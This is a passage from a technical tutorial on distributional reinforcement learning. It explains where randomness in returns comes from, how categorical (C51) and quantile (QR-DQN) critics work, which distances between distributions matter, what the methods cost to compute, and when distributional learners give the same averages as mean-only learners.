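# Learning return distributions or only averages in random environments: when it helps a reinforcement learner

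## Identify where the randomness comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent is in a state (a description of its situation) and chooses an action. The environment then produces a reward, which is a number, and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. The agent isn't told the correct actions, so it has to work out which of its past actions contributed to a reward that may arrive much later.

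Immediate reward is a poor guide to which action is best. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves as a flying phone mast. Hovering over a crowd earns a high reward now, but a drone with a low battery does better over the whole mission if it leaves to recharge. The agent therefore tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of future rewards from a given point, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. According to Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, γ can represent a real preference for early reward, a chance of 1 − γ per step that the task ends, or simply a device for reducing the variance of learning. On the third interpretation, discounting is already a way to cope with noisy returns.

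Most agents learn an average. Q(s, a) denotes the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(S′, A′)],

where E means "average of", R is the reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The value of acting now equals the average reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands. This gives a learning rule. After one step the agent has an actual reward r and an actual next state s′, so it computes r + γ Q(s′, a′) and moves Q(s, a) a little towards the result. That result is a bootstrapped target, because part of it is the agent's own current prediction. In Q-learning, the classic version, a′ is the action with the highest predicted value.

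A table of Q values is enough for small problems, but a video game has too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead. The deep Q-network (DQN) trains such a network on random samples of stored experience. It computes the targets with an older copy of the network so that they don't shift at every update. The part of an agent that predicts returns is called its critic, and a critic that learns only Q does mean-only learning.

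### From an average to a distribution

Suppose an action ends the episode and returns 0 or 10 with equal chance. Its average return is 5, although it never returns 5. Mean-only learning stores only that average, while distributional learning stores the two possible returns and their probabilities, at least approximately.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built a DQN-style agent on this idea, starting from the distributional Bellman equation:

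Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′).

Z is the random return, and Q is its average. The sign =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though individual draws may differ. We get the return distribution at the current state and action by multiplying the returns from the next state and action by γ, adding the reward, and mixing the results over all possible rewards and next steps. If an earlier step earns a certain reward of 1 and leads to the coin flip above, then at γ = 0.9 its return is 1 or 10, each with probability one half.

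The average of 1 and 10 is 5.5. The ordinary Bellman equation also gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, because taking averages on both sides of the distributional equation yields the ordinary one. An agent that picks the action with the highest average uses only the average of its learned distribution, which it could have learned directly. Bellemare and colleagues call it surprising that performance should differ at all. They argue that distributions matter "in the presence of approximation", when a network has to fit many states at once from limited samples. They illustrate this with the game *Space Invaders*, where firing too early can lose the game. The learned distribution keeps the losing outcome separate from survival, while a critic that learns only the mean combines them into one number that describes neither. This is a plausible explanation for why their agent did well, but a picture of one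 learned distribution isn't enough to establish it.

### Seven causes of the same spread

A critic can correctly learn that the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability without identifying the cause. The same distribution can come from a random environment, the agent's own behaviour, or a perfectly predictable environment that the agent observes poorly. These causes need different remedies, and an agent's tolerance of one is weak evidence that it will tolerate another. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) added several kinds of uncertainty to Atari games and trained two agents that learn a predictive model of the game. Random events cut scores in *Breakout* to 15 percent of baseline. Hiding the clock and score in *Boxing* did no harm, and one agent's average rose slightly, from 84.2 to 86.9. The experiment used three training runs per setting and did not compare kinds of critic, but its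 results are reason enough to find out which kind of noise a task has before choosing a remedy.

The first source to check is randomness in rewards and transitions. This is environment stochasticity in the strict sense, because it remains when the state and action are known. The return distribution captures both, including how they accumulate over later steps. In a simulator, you can test for this randomness by repeatedly restoring one saved state, taking the same action, and logging the reward and full next state. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the standard software for training agents on Atari games, provides commands that save and restore the emulator's state, including its memory and registers. Varying next states point to random transitions, and rewards that vary even when the next state stays the same point to reward noise. The chance of missing an event with probability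 p in all n replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. Twenty replays therefore miss a 15 percent event about 4 percent of the time, and it takes about 300 replays to get a similarly low chance of missing a 1 percent event.

This check can mislead if the saved state includes the random-number generator, because every replay then draws the same "random" numbers and a noisy environment looks deterministic. Shimmy's *Atari Environments*, the documentation of a library that wraps the emulator, describes a save function that can include the generator but leaves it out by default. It is best to run the check both with and without the generator saved. If outcomes vary when it isn't saved but match when it is, the variation comes from the generator.

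The replay check shows that plain Atari games are deterministic. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that each game starts in the same state, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. The paper recommends sticky actions, a setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the chosen one. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the default probability of a repeat is 0.25, the highest at which human testers noticed no lag. Replaying an action can reveal this randomness only if the action differs from the one before it, since otherwise a repeat changes nothing. The previous action also becomes part of the state, so an agent that cannot see it faces hidden state as well as randomness.

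The agent's own policy is another source of randomness. In a deterministic environment where moving left returns 0 and moving right returns 10, the return still varies if the agent explores by choosing at random. Z includes this variation because A′ is drawn from the policy. Running the agent again with exploration switched off removes it, and any remaining spread comes from the environment. A policy that changes during training is harder to account for. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a typical setup such as DQN on Atari, the highest-valued action changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. Targets computed at different moments then describe different policies, and the learned distribution may be a mixture that matches none of them. One way to measure this is to record the preferred action in each of a fixed batch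 of states and count how many change after a few updates.

Outcomes can also look random because of hidden state. If two rooms look identical but an action always gives a reward of 0 in one and 10 in the other, the outcome looks like a coin flip to the agent, even though nothing is random. This is usually called state aliasing. Barsainyan and colleagues split the variance of what follows an observation into two terms. The first is the average variance within each true state, which is real randomness, and the second is the variance between the averages of the true states, which is aliasing. The same split works for returns. A real coin flip between 0 and 10 and the two rooms, if equally common, both give a variance of 25, but it is all in the first term for the coin and all in the second for the rooms.

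One can separate these terms with a simulator by saving several states that produce the same observation and replaying the same action repeatedly from each. If the results are constant within each state but differ between states, the randomness comes from aliasing. Without a simulator, one can give the agent more history, such as several recent video frames, and check whether the predicted spread narrows. This test is only partial, because some hidden variables can't be inferred from the history. In the Atari game *Pong*, for instance, the exact moment of reward depends on internal registers that never appear on screen.

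When the state is hidden, an agent should in principle keep a return distribution for each belief, where a belief is a set of probabilities over the states it might be in. *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty* (Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad, 2026) works this out for planning with a known model. Its planner stores one return distribution per possible state and mixes them in proportion to the belief. In two small test problems, this planner, which still chose by averages, closely reproduced the values of a mean-only planner in the same number of iterations, but used more computation. So hidden state alone does not give return distributions an advantage over averages, at least when the planner has the model and tracks beliefs correctly, neither of which is true of a typical deep agent.

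Observation noise can look like hidden state to the agent, but you can test for it by freezing the environment and reading the sensors repeatedly. If the readings vary while replays of a fixed action from the same true state agree, the noise is in the sensing. The critic then learns the returns that follow each reading, mixed over the true states that could have produced it. The noise doesn't change the environment's rules, but it may lower the returns the agent collects, because the agent acts on misreadings. If an adversary chooses the errors, there may be no stable probabilities to learn, and the learned distribution reflects whatever attack the agent met in training.

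Other learning agents cause a similar instability. To any one agent, the others are part of the transitions. If their policies are fixed, their unpredictability is ordinary transition randomness, and the return distribution captures it. If they are also learning, the transition probabilities drift, and a distribution fitted to all of training includes returns earned against policies the others no longer use. Barsainyan and colleagues call time-varying dynamics concept drift and measure it as the divergence between the transition probabilities at two times. They study single-agent games, but the measure also applies to multiple agents. A researcher can save the other agents' networks early and late in training, replay the same situations against both versions, and compare the resulting histograms.

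The last cause is deterministic chaos. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) say in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* that the field often conflates it with noise. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two states grows roughly as e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. With λ = 0.7 per step, an error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the state itself in about thirty steps. Exact replays still match, so the replay check alone does not detect chaos. Detecting it requires nudging the saved state slightly and replaying the same actions. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this test to rewards and finds policies that perform well on average but lose heavily after a single small nudge. If the agent saw the exact state and acted deterministically, each state would have only one return. Returns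 vary for the agent because sensors and networks cannot tell neighbouring states apart.

### Outcome randomness, ignorance and worst cases

All these distributions describe outcomes, not how much the agent still has to learn. The two are easy to confuse, partly because early papers, including the 2017 one, used "value distribution" for what is now usually called the return distribution. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates the terms. A return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, the chance in the outcomes themselves, while a distribution over values describes epistemic uncertainty, the agent's uncertainty about the average return because it does not know the environment's dynamics. After 10,000 tries of the coin-flip action, the returns still have a standard deviation of 5, but the standard error of their average has fallen to 0.05. An untried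 action that always gives a reward of 9 has no randomness, but the agent knows nothing about its average.

An agent that confuses randomness in returns with its own ignorance can keep choosing the worse action. Some exploration methods draw one plausible value per action from the agent's beliefs and take the action with the highest draw. This works because the draws vary less as the agent learns. Suppose the agent draws from the return distributions instead, and chooses between the coin flip and the action that always pays 9. Half the draws for the coin flip are 10, so the agent picks it half the time, forever, and each time earns 4 less on average than the other action pays. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that using return distributions as a measure of ignorance can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions.

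A practitioner can estimate ignorance and outcome randomness separately. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) represents the return distribution by quantiles, return values that each mark a fixed cumulative probability, and considers many plausible settings of the network's weights. The variation in the same quantile between settings measures ignorance. To measure outcome randomness, the method averages each quantile over the settings and takes the spread of those averages. The spread of a single network's quantiles is a biased estimate of that randomness because the network's own errors affect it. A few networks trained from different random seeds are a rough substitute for the full set of weight settings.

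"Distributionally robust" reinforcement learning is a third category, in which the distribution is over next states rather than returns, and the agent treats it as uncertain. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition, which starts with a nominal transition model, allows every model within some distance of it, and judges a policy by its worst performance over that set. If the set lets the coin's chance of 10 fall from 0.50 to 0.35, the action's worst-case value is 3.5. This calculation needs only averages, so a mean-only critic can do it.

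### Three meanings of robustness

Suppose the agent must choose between the coin flip, which averages 5, and a sure 4. An agent that maximises the average should take the coin flip, and robustness during training means that it learns to do so even though its targets are noisy. Distributional learning might help the agent learn this choice while its goal remains to maximise the average.

A risk-averse agent has a different goal. Poupart (2025) lists several such objectives in *Lecture 9*, including the average minus λ times the variance (λ here is a penalty weight, unrelated to chaos). At λ = 0.1 the coin flip scores 5 − 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, so the agent takes the sure 4. A return distribution is clearly useful here because the objective depends on more than the average. But the agent's goal can lead it to accept a lower average and avoid disasters, so neither result shows how well it learns from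 noisy data.

Robustness to changes after training concerns an environment that differs from the one the agent learned in. *DR-SAC* (2025) presents a distributionally robust method that prepares for such changes by optimising against the worst model in a set of possible models. The worst-case agent above also takes the sure 4, because it values the coin flip at 3.5. It arrives at that value by allowing for error in the probability of one half, not by considering the spread of outcomes. *ORVIT* (2025) distinguishes this problem from learning on corrupted training data and notes that methods for the two are not directly comparable. Sticky actions test training robustness, meaning how well the agent learns under noise, when they are on during both training and evaluation. If they are on only during evaluation, the score reflects how well a finished policy copes with a change.

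## Build a learner that predicts the return distribution

A return distribution can have any shape, but a network has a fixed number of outputs, so every distributional learner stores an approximation. The two main designs are categorical representations, which fix a list of possible returns and learn their probabilities, and quantile representations, which fix the probabilities and learn the returns. Converting DQN to either design requires changing only the output layer and the loss (the error measure that training reduces).

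### The categorical update

C51, the agent that Bellemare and colleagues built in 2017, is named for its 51 grid values, which run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. For each action, the network outputs one score per grid value, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Multiplying each grid value by its probability and summing the results gives the action's average return.

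To learn from a transition with reward r and next state s′, the agent starts with the predicted return distribution of the action that has the highest average return in s′. It multiplies every grid value by γ and adds r. The results usually fall between grid values, where the network has no output, so the agent projects the distribution back onto the grid by splitting each result's probability between the two neighbouring grid values, with more going to the nearer one.

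For example, suppose the grid is 0, 5 and 10, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state's return is the coin flip between 0 and 10. The value 10 moves to 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is on the grid. The value 0 moves to 1, which is a fifth of the way from 0 to 5, so four fifths of its probability goes to 0 and one fifth to 5.

| Grid value | 0 | 5 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state's probabilities | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
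| Projected target | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Splitting the probability between neighbouring grid points according to distance preserves the average, so it equals the mean-only target of 5.5. Moving each value to the nearest grid point would turn the 1 into a 0 and lower the average to 5. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that a tabular version of the algorithm finds the optimal policy if that policy is unique and the targets stay within the grid. They note that the proof would fail with nearest-point rounding. Preserving the average also limits what the method can add to mean-only learning. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that some categorical updates produce exactly the same averages as a mean-only learner.

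The projection does increase the spread, raising the variance of the returns 1 and 10 from 20.25 to 22.25. Each bootstrapped target can add a little more, so a C51 agent may predict a spread of returns even where the return is certain. Bellemare and colleagues saw something like this in Atari games, where the learned distributions were often close to bell curves although the emulator is deterministic. They attribute this to the repeated discretisation. A wide C51 distribution is therefore poor evidence that the environment is random.

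In the last step, the agent trains the network to output the projected target. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the sum of each target probability times the logarithm of the predicted one. It is lowest when the two distributions match. Classifiers use the same loss, and here the grid values are the classes. Gradient descent changes each score in proportion to the target probability minus the predicted one. If the network currently predicts one third for each grid value, the three scores in the example change in the proportions +0.07, −0.23 and +0.17. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that this well-behaved loss may explain part of C51's success. A mean-only learner can also use it, as HL-Gauss does.

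Adding grid values always raised scores on the five games used for tuning, and too few led to poor play. The main inconvenience is having to choose the grid's range in advance. If the reward in the example were 101, both moved values would lie far above the grid, so the whole target would be placed at the top of the grid, 10, and its average would be 10 instead of 105.5.

### The quantile update

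*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) removed the need to set a range of returns in advance by having the agent learn the return values themselves. The agent, QR-DQN, outputs 200 values per action, each with probability 1/200. With m values, the i-th estimates the return at cumulative probability τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m), so two values would estimate the 25th and 75th percentiles. The predicted average return is the average of the m values.

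Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, give the rule for a learner that keeps a table of states:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α (τᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ).

Here θᵢ is the i-th value and α is the step size. Each value θⱼ stored at the next state gives one target, r + γθⱼ(s′). The 0.25 value stops drifting when a quarter of the targets lie below it, which is the definition of a 0.25 quantile. The rule uses only the sign of each error, meaning whether the target lies above or below the current value.

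In the same transition as before, the next-state quantiles are 0 and 10, the current quantiles are 2 and 6, and the step size is 0.4. The targets are 1 and 10, so half of them lie below each current quantile. The lower quantile moves by 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.1 and the upper one by 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.5) = +0.1. Their average stays at 4, while a mean-only learner moves from 4 to 4 + 0.4 × (5.5 − 4) = 4.6. If the reward is 101, the targets are 101 and 110. Neither lies below a current quantile, so the quantiles move up by 0.1 and 0.3.

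| | Start | After reward 1 | After reward 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quantile | 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Upper quantile | 6 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Average of quantiles | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Mean-only estimate | 4 | 4.6 | 44.6 |

The large reward moves the quantile average by only 0.2, because the quantile learner's steps are bounded, and moves the mean-only estimate by 40.6. Bounded steps protect the quantile learner if the 101 was a fluke, but they slow learning when the targets are reliable. If the reward is 101 every time, the lower quantile needs about a thousand updates to reach 101, whereas the mean-only learner closes 99 percent of its gap in ten. Even with a reward of 1 on every visit, the quantiles take about forty updates to settle near 1 and 10.

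This comparison is with plain temporal-difference learning. DQN already limits the effect of large errors by clipping them. Dabney and colleagues point out that this amounts to using a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With errors clipped at 1, the mean-only estimate in the table would move by 0.4 after either reward. But clipping also keeps the learner from settling exactly on the average when the targets are skewed. QR-DQN's better-scoring version also uses a Huber-style loss, so its steps shrink when an error is smaller than 1.

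The quantile average can be wrong too. Suppose a return is 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. Its average is 10, but the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles are both 0, so a learner that uses only those two quantiles predicts an average of 0. With ten quantiles, one would be 100 and the predicted average would be 10. For bounded rewards, Rowland and colleagues show that this error is at most a constant divided by m, the number of quantiles, and they report that a few tens of quantiles are usually enough in practice.

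### Distances between distributions

Both learners build targets from their own predictions, so it isn't obvious that repeating the update leads to the right distribution. To show that it does, we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

In its simplest version, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Turning a guaranteed return of 0 into a guaranteed return of 10 moves all the probability by 10, so the distance is 10. Turning a guaranteed 5 into a coin flip between 0 and 10 moves all of it by 5, so the distance is 5, even though both average 5. The distance also equals the area between the two cumulative curves, which show the probability of a return at or below each value. Other versions give longer moves more weight, and the extreme version counts only the longest move.

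The Cramér distance also compares the cumulative curves, but it squares the gap between them at each value, adds up the squares along the axis, and takes the square root of the total. For a guaranteed 0 and a guaranteed 10, the gap is 1 over a length of 10, so the distance is √10, or about 3.2. For the guaranteed 5 and the coin flip, the gap is one half over the same length, so the distance is about 1.6.

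Both distances depend on how far apart the returns are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which C51 minimises through its cross-entropy loss, compares only the probabilities of matching values, so a guaranteed return of 0 is infinitely far from a guaranteed return of either 10 or 0.1. C51 therefore has to move its target back onto the grid before computing the loss.

The Wasserstein distance gives a simple argument for convergence when the policy is fixed. If two guesses about the return distributions are at most d apart at every state and action, applying the distributional Bellman update to both leaves them at most γd apart. Multiplying the returns by γ reduces every distance by that factor, and adding the reward shifts both distributions equally, which leaves the distance between them unchanged. The update then mixes over next states and actions, using the same probabilities for both guesses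 because the environment and policy are the same, so the mixtures are no further apart than the furthest pair that went into them.

Mathematicians call this a contraction. The update leaves the true return distribution unchanged, so if one guess is the true distribution, repeated updates bring the other closer to it. At γ = 0.9, 22 updates cut the largest possible error to less than a tenth of its initial value. Bellemare and colleagues proved the result for returns in 2017 and noted that it fails when distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The argument also requires a fixed policy, because under greedy choice two guesses may favour different actions and so mix different distributions.

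A working learner also has to project after every update, which can invalidate the argument. Rowland and colleagues (2018) show that C51's projection can increase the distance between distributions under versions of the Wasserstein distance that give longer moves more weight. The projection never increases the Cramér distance, because it selects the distribution on the grid that is closest in Cramér distance. Together, the update and projection multiply the largest Cramér distance by at most √γ, or about 0.95 at γ = 0.9. For quantile values, Dabney and colleagues prove a contraction by γ in the version of the Wasserstein distance that counts only the longest move.

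The categorical learner's limit still differs from the true distribution, but *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) notes that adding grid values can make the difference as small as desired. If all returns fit within the grid, the 2018 bound on the squared Cramér error is the largest grid spacing divided by 1 − γ. For C51, with a spacing of 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40, which is uninformative because the squared distance between two distributions on [−10, 10] can't exceed 20.

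Training directly on the Wasserstein distance gives the wrong answer when a learner sees one sample at a time, as Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) show in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*. Suppose an outcome is 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and the learner predicts a 1 with probability q. The prediction's Wasserstein distance from a sample is 1 − q if the sample is 1 and q if it is 0. The average is 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 0, so the learner would end up predicting that 1 never occurs. The squared Cramér distance averages to 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is smallest at the correct q = 0.3. Quantile regression, which QR-DQN uses for its updates, also avoids the problem. Its loss is smallest at the quantile values closest to the full target in Wasserstein distance, and its sample gradients are correct on average.

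### Implicit quantiles and continuous actions

QR-DQN learns a fixed set of quantiles. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) instead makes the cumulative probability τ an input to the network. The agent draws τ at random between 0 and 1, and the network outputs the return at that quantile. Because τ can take any value in this range, the number of outputs no longer limits the detail of the distribution. For each transition, the agent draws several values of τ for the current state and several more for the next state, and applies the quantile loss to every pair. To choose an action, it averages the outputs for 32 random draws of τ.

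In a test on six Atari games, eight draws on each side gave most of the long-run benefit. Even a single draw on each side scored about three times as high as DQN late in training. The researchers had expected similar performance, because with one draw the loss has a single term, like DQN's. The higher score suggests that the gain doesn't come only from fitting many predictions at each update.

On 57 Atari games, with human performance set to 100 percent, the median scores were 79 percent for DQN, 178 percent for C51 and 218 percent for implicit quantiles. QR-DQN scored 199 percent with the plain quantile loss and 211 percent with the Huber version. These are each agent's best results during training, and the DQN and C51 figures come from a single run. QR-DQN also replaced DQN's optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, so its lead over DQN is not purely due to learning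 a distribution.

A network that predicts many quantiles can put them in the wrong order, for example with the 0.3 quantile above the 0.4 quantile. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes later designs that enforce the order. It also describes a 2025 network that learns expectiles alongside quantiles. Expectiles depend on the sizes of errors as well as their signs, and the 0.5 expectile is the average.

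The agents described so far compare a short list of actions. A robot that sets motor forces has infinitely many possible actions, so an actor-critic agent trains a second network, the actor, to propose an action that the critic rates highly. In a distributional actor-critic, the critic predicts return distributions. D4PG, from 2018, uses a categorical critic. DSAC uses a bell curve, which needs only an average and a variance but cannot represent two separate outcomes such as 0 and 10.

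### Particles, moment matching and flows

Recent designs mostly try to represent distributions that grids and quantiles handle badly. For example, an agent with separate rewards for speed, energy use and safety may need to know how they vary together. A grid with 51 values for each reward needs 51³ = 132,651 cells. Quantiles are hard to extend to this case because vectors have no natural order from low to high.

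*Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) uses particles, which are movable return values with equal probabilities and no fixed quantiles. Training moves the predicted particles until they resemble the target particles. Moment matching, in use since 2021, does this by scoring the similarity of pairs of particles and comparing the average score within each set to the average score between the sets. Debes and Tuytelaars instead project the return vectors onto many random directions and compare the resulting one-dimensional distributions, for which Wasserstein and Cramér distances take little compute. They prove that the update still contracts when all rewards share a discount factor.

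Particles with equal probabilities cannot represent very rare events accurately. With 128 particles, the smallest probability above zero is 1/128, or about 0.8 percent, so a catastrophe with probability 0.5 percent is either missed or given too high a probability. Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no training loss can remove this limit. They add a network that learns the direction in which probability density rises at each point, and use it to draw any number of extra return samples. Their critic estimates rare events more accurately than particle critics with the same number of particles. On simulated robots, its distribution was the most accurate in three of four tasks, but the agent's return was on par with the others.

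A flow critic generates a return by drawing random noise from a bell curve and moving it in small steps along a learned velocity. In training, it takes a noise value such as −1 and a bootstrapped target such as 10, picks a random point on the line between them, and adjusts the velocity there towards 10 − (−1) = 11. Averaged over many pairs, these velocities carry the bell curve to the target distribution. The shape of the learned distribution is not limited by a grid or a fixed number of values. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Flow Reinforcement Learning with State-Aware Exploration*, use the average of several draws to improve the policy. In one task, where a simulated humanoid learns to run, their agent beat the standard mean-only agent SAC by 112 percent. Their agent also uses a new kind of policy and a new exploration method, so it is unclear how much the critic contributed.

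### Computing costs

The extra work depends on the representation and on how the learner compares a prediction with its target.

| Critic | Numbers stored or drawn per action | Work per target and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | 1 | One subtraction |
| Categorical, N grid values | N (51 in C51) | Proportional to N on an even grid |
| Quantile, m values | m (200 in QR-DQN) | m² comparisons, or about m log m with sorting |
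| Implicit quantile | One per random draw | All pairs of draws (64 with eight on each side) |
| Particles with moment matching, n particles | n | Proportional to n² |
| Flow | One per random draw | Several network evaluations per draw |

C51 trained at roughly 75 percent of DQN's speed in the original implementation, so a run that takes DQN three days would take C51 four. An uneven grid takes more computation, because the learner has to search for each moved value's neighbours. *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this by projecting a single point, the reward plus the discounted average return from the next state. Its learner keeps only the randomness of the next step.

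Comparing every pair of values in QR-DQN takes 40,000 comparisons per transition. Rowland and colleagues describe a faster way to apply the sign-based rule, which is to sort the next state's values once and look up where each current value falls. With 200 values, this takes a few thousand operations. Sorting also makes Wasserstein and Cramér distances fast to compute when each reward is a single number. When rewards are vectors, computing the exact Wasserstein distance takes time that grows faster than n³, which is the main practical reason for projecting onto random directions.

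A small problem with a known answer is an easy way to test a new implementation. Dabney and colleagues used a two-room grid with wind and a 10 percent chance of a random move at each step. They ran a fixed policy 1,000 times to record the true distribution of returns, then trained a mean-only learner and a quantile learner with 32 values for 10,000 episodes each. Both converged to the correct average, and the Wasserstein distance between the quantile learner's predictions and the recorded returns shrank during training. If an implementation gets the average right but this distance stays large, there is probably an error in its targets or its quantile levels. That error might never show up in the scores of an agent that acts on averages.

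## Check whether the learner can differ from a mean-only one

The projection in a categorical learner preserves the average. If the rest of the update does too, an agent that acts on averages behaves exactly like one that learned only averages. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Clare Lyle, Pablo Samuel Castro and Marc Bellemare, 2019) works out when this happens. These cases are worth ruling out before running any experiment, because learning the distribution gives no advantage in them, however noisy the task is.

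### Two learners on the same experience

Lyle and colleagues use what they call the coupled-updates method. A mean-only learner and a distributional learner start with the same estimated average return for every state and action. They then receive the same sequence of states, actions and rewards, and each applies its own version of the same update. The two updates are expectation-equivalent if the averages still agree after every step, for every possible stream of experience.

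To prove that two learners with the same starting averages are equivalent, we only need to show that one step keeps those averages equal, since the same argument applies to each later step. The easiest case is a learner that knows the environment and applies the distributional Bellman equation exactly at every state. Its averages follow the ordinary Bellman equation, so they stay equal to the mean-only learner's.

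A learner that has only samples moves part of the way towards each target. In a table, the distributional version of this is the mixture update:

new distribution = (1 − α) × old distribution + α × target distribution,

where α is the step size. Suppose the learner is currently certain of a return of 5, the target is the projected one from the earlier example, and α is 0.5.

| Grid value | 0 | 5 | 10 | Average |
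|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Target | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| New prediction | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

The mean-only learner moves from 5 to 5 + 0.5 × (5.5 − 5) = 5.25. The distributional learner has gone from certainty to a wide spread, but its average is also 5.25. The two match because an average is a weighted sum of probabilities, so mixing two distributions mixes their averages in the same proportions.

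The result also holds for one kind of gradient descent, in which a categorical learner stores cumulative probabilities instead of ordinary ones and follows the gradient of the squared Cramér distance. On an evenly spaced grid, the gradient with respect to each cumulative probability is proportional to its gap from the target. In the example, the current values are 0, 1 and 1, and the target values are 0.4, 0.5 and 1. A suitable step closes half of each gap, giving 0.2, 0.75 and 1, which is the new prediction in the table written cumulatively. Lyle and colleagues prove that this update is expectation-equivalent if its step size is α divided by twice the grid spacing.

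### The assumptions behind the result

The grid has to cover every attainable return, so if rewards never exceed R in size, it must extend at least from −R/(1 − γ) to R/(1 − γ). With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this range is −100 to 100, ten times that of C51's grid. A narrower grid can break the equivalence even when real returns stay inside it, because a bootstrapped target also depends on the learner's predictions, which may put probability near the grid's edge.

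Even a slight overshoot can make the distributional learner's average wrong. If the reward in the earlier coin-flip example is 2 instead of 1, the returns become 2 and 11, and the projection cuts the 11 to 10. The distributional learner's target then averages 6, while the mean-only learner's target is the correct 6.5.

The starting averages must match too. If they don't, and the policy is fixed, the gap between the two learners' averages fades as learning proceeds. Noise in the rewards doesn't affect the gap, because the rewards cancel when one update is subtracted from the other. But while the gap lasts, one learner's estimates are more optimistic than the other's, so if the policy isn't fixed, the two may try different actions. Someone comparing their score curves could easily mistake the resulting difference for a benefit of learning distributions.

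### Linear features

A table treats every state separately, so it can't test the idea that distributions help when a learner has to generalise. The simplest learner that does generalise is linear. It describes each state and action by a list of numbers, the features φ, and predicts the average return as a weighted sum of them. A linear categorical learner predicts every cumulative probability as its own weighted sum of the same features. With F for the target's cumulative probabilities and W for the table of weights, its update is

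W ← W + α (F − Wφ) φᵀ.

The two learners' averages still match. On a grid with spacing 1, the average equals the top grid value minus the sum of the cumulative probabilities at the grid values below it. Any change in those probabilities therefore changes the average, by the same amount as the mean-only learner's update. An update at one state also changes predictions at other states to the extent that their features overlap, and this overlap is the same for both learners.

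This proof assumes that the predicted probabilities add up to 1 at every state, although some may be negative. If the totals start at 1, they stay there, because the target's total is also 1 and there is no error in the total to correct. Bellemare, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation*, drop the assumption and let the learner output any numbers, with a penalty when the total differs from 1. They prove that the method converges for a fixed policy, but their guarantee for the average is weaker than the standard one for mean-only learning. With one choice of penalty, the bound on the average's squared error has a factor equal to the number of grid values, while the mean-only bound has a factor of 1. They call the comparison slightly misleading, because their analysis lets the grid widen as it gains values. A looser bound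 doesn't prove that the errors are larger, but it doesn't support the idea that learning a distribution is a better way to estimate the average.

Keeping the total fixed removes at least part of this handicap. Peng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analyse a linear categorical learner whose totals are always 1. The amount of experience it needs to learn the return distribution matches the known bounds for learning only the average, and doesn't grow with the number of grid values. So someone who needs the distribution for another purpose, such as measuring risk, can learn it with little extra data.

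### Explanations that equivalence rules out

The equivalence holds on each individual stream of experience, and its proof doesn't depend on what produced the stream. The rewards may be coin flips, the emulator may repeat actions, a sensor may misread, or another agent may change its policy halfway through. With a table indexed by what the agent observes, these only change the numbers that both learners receive, so more randomness can't make their averages differ.

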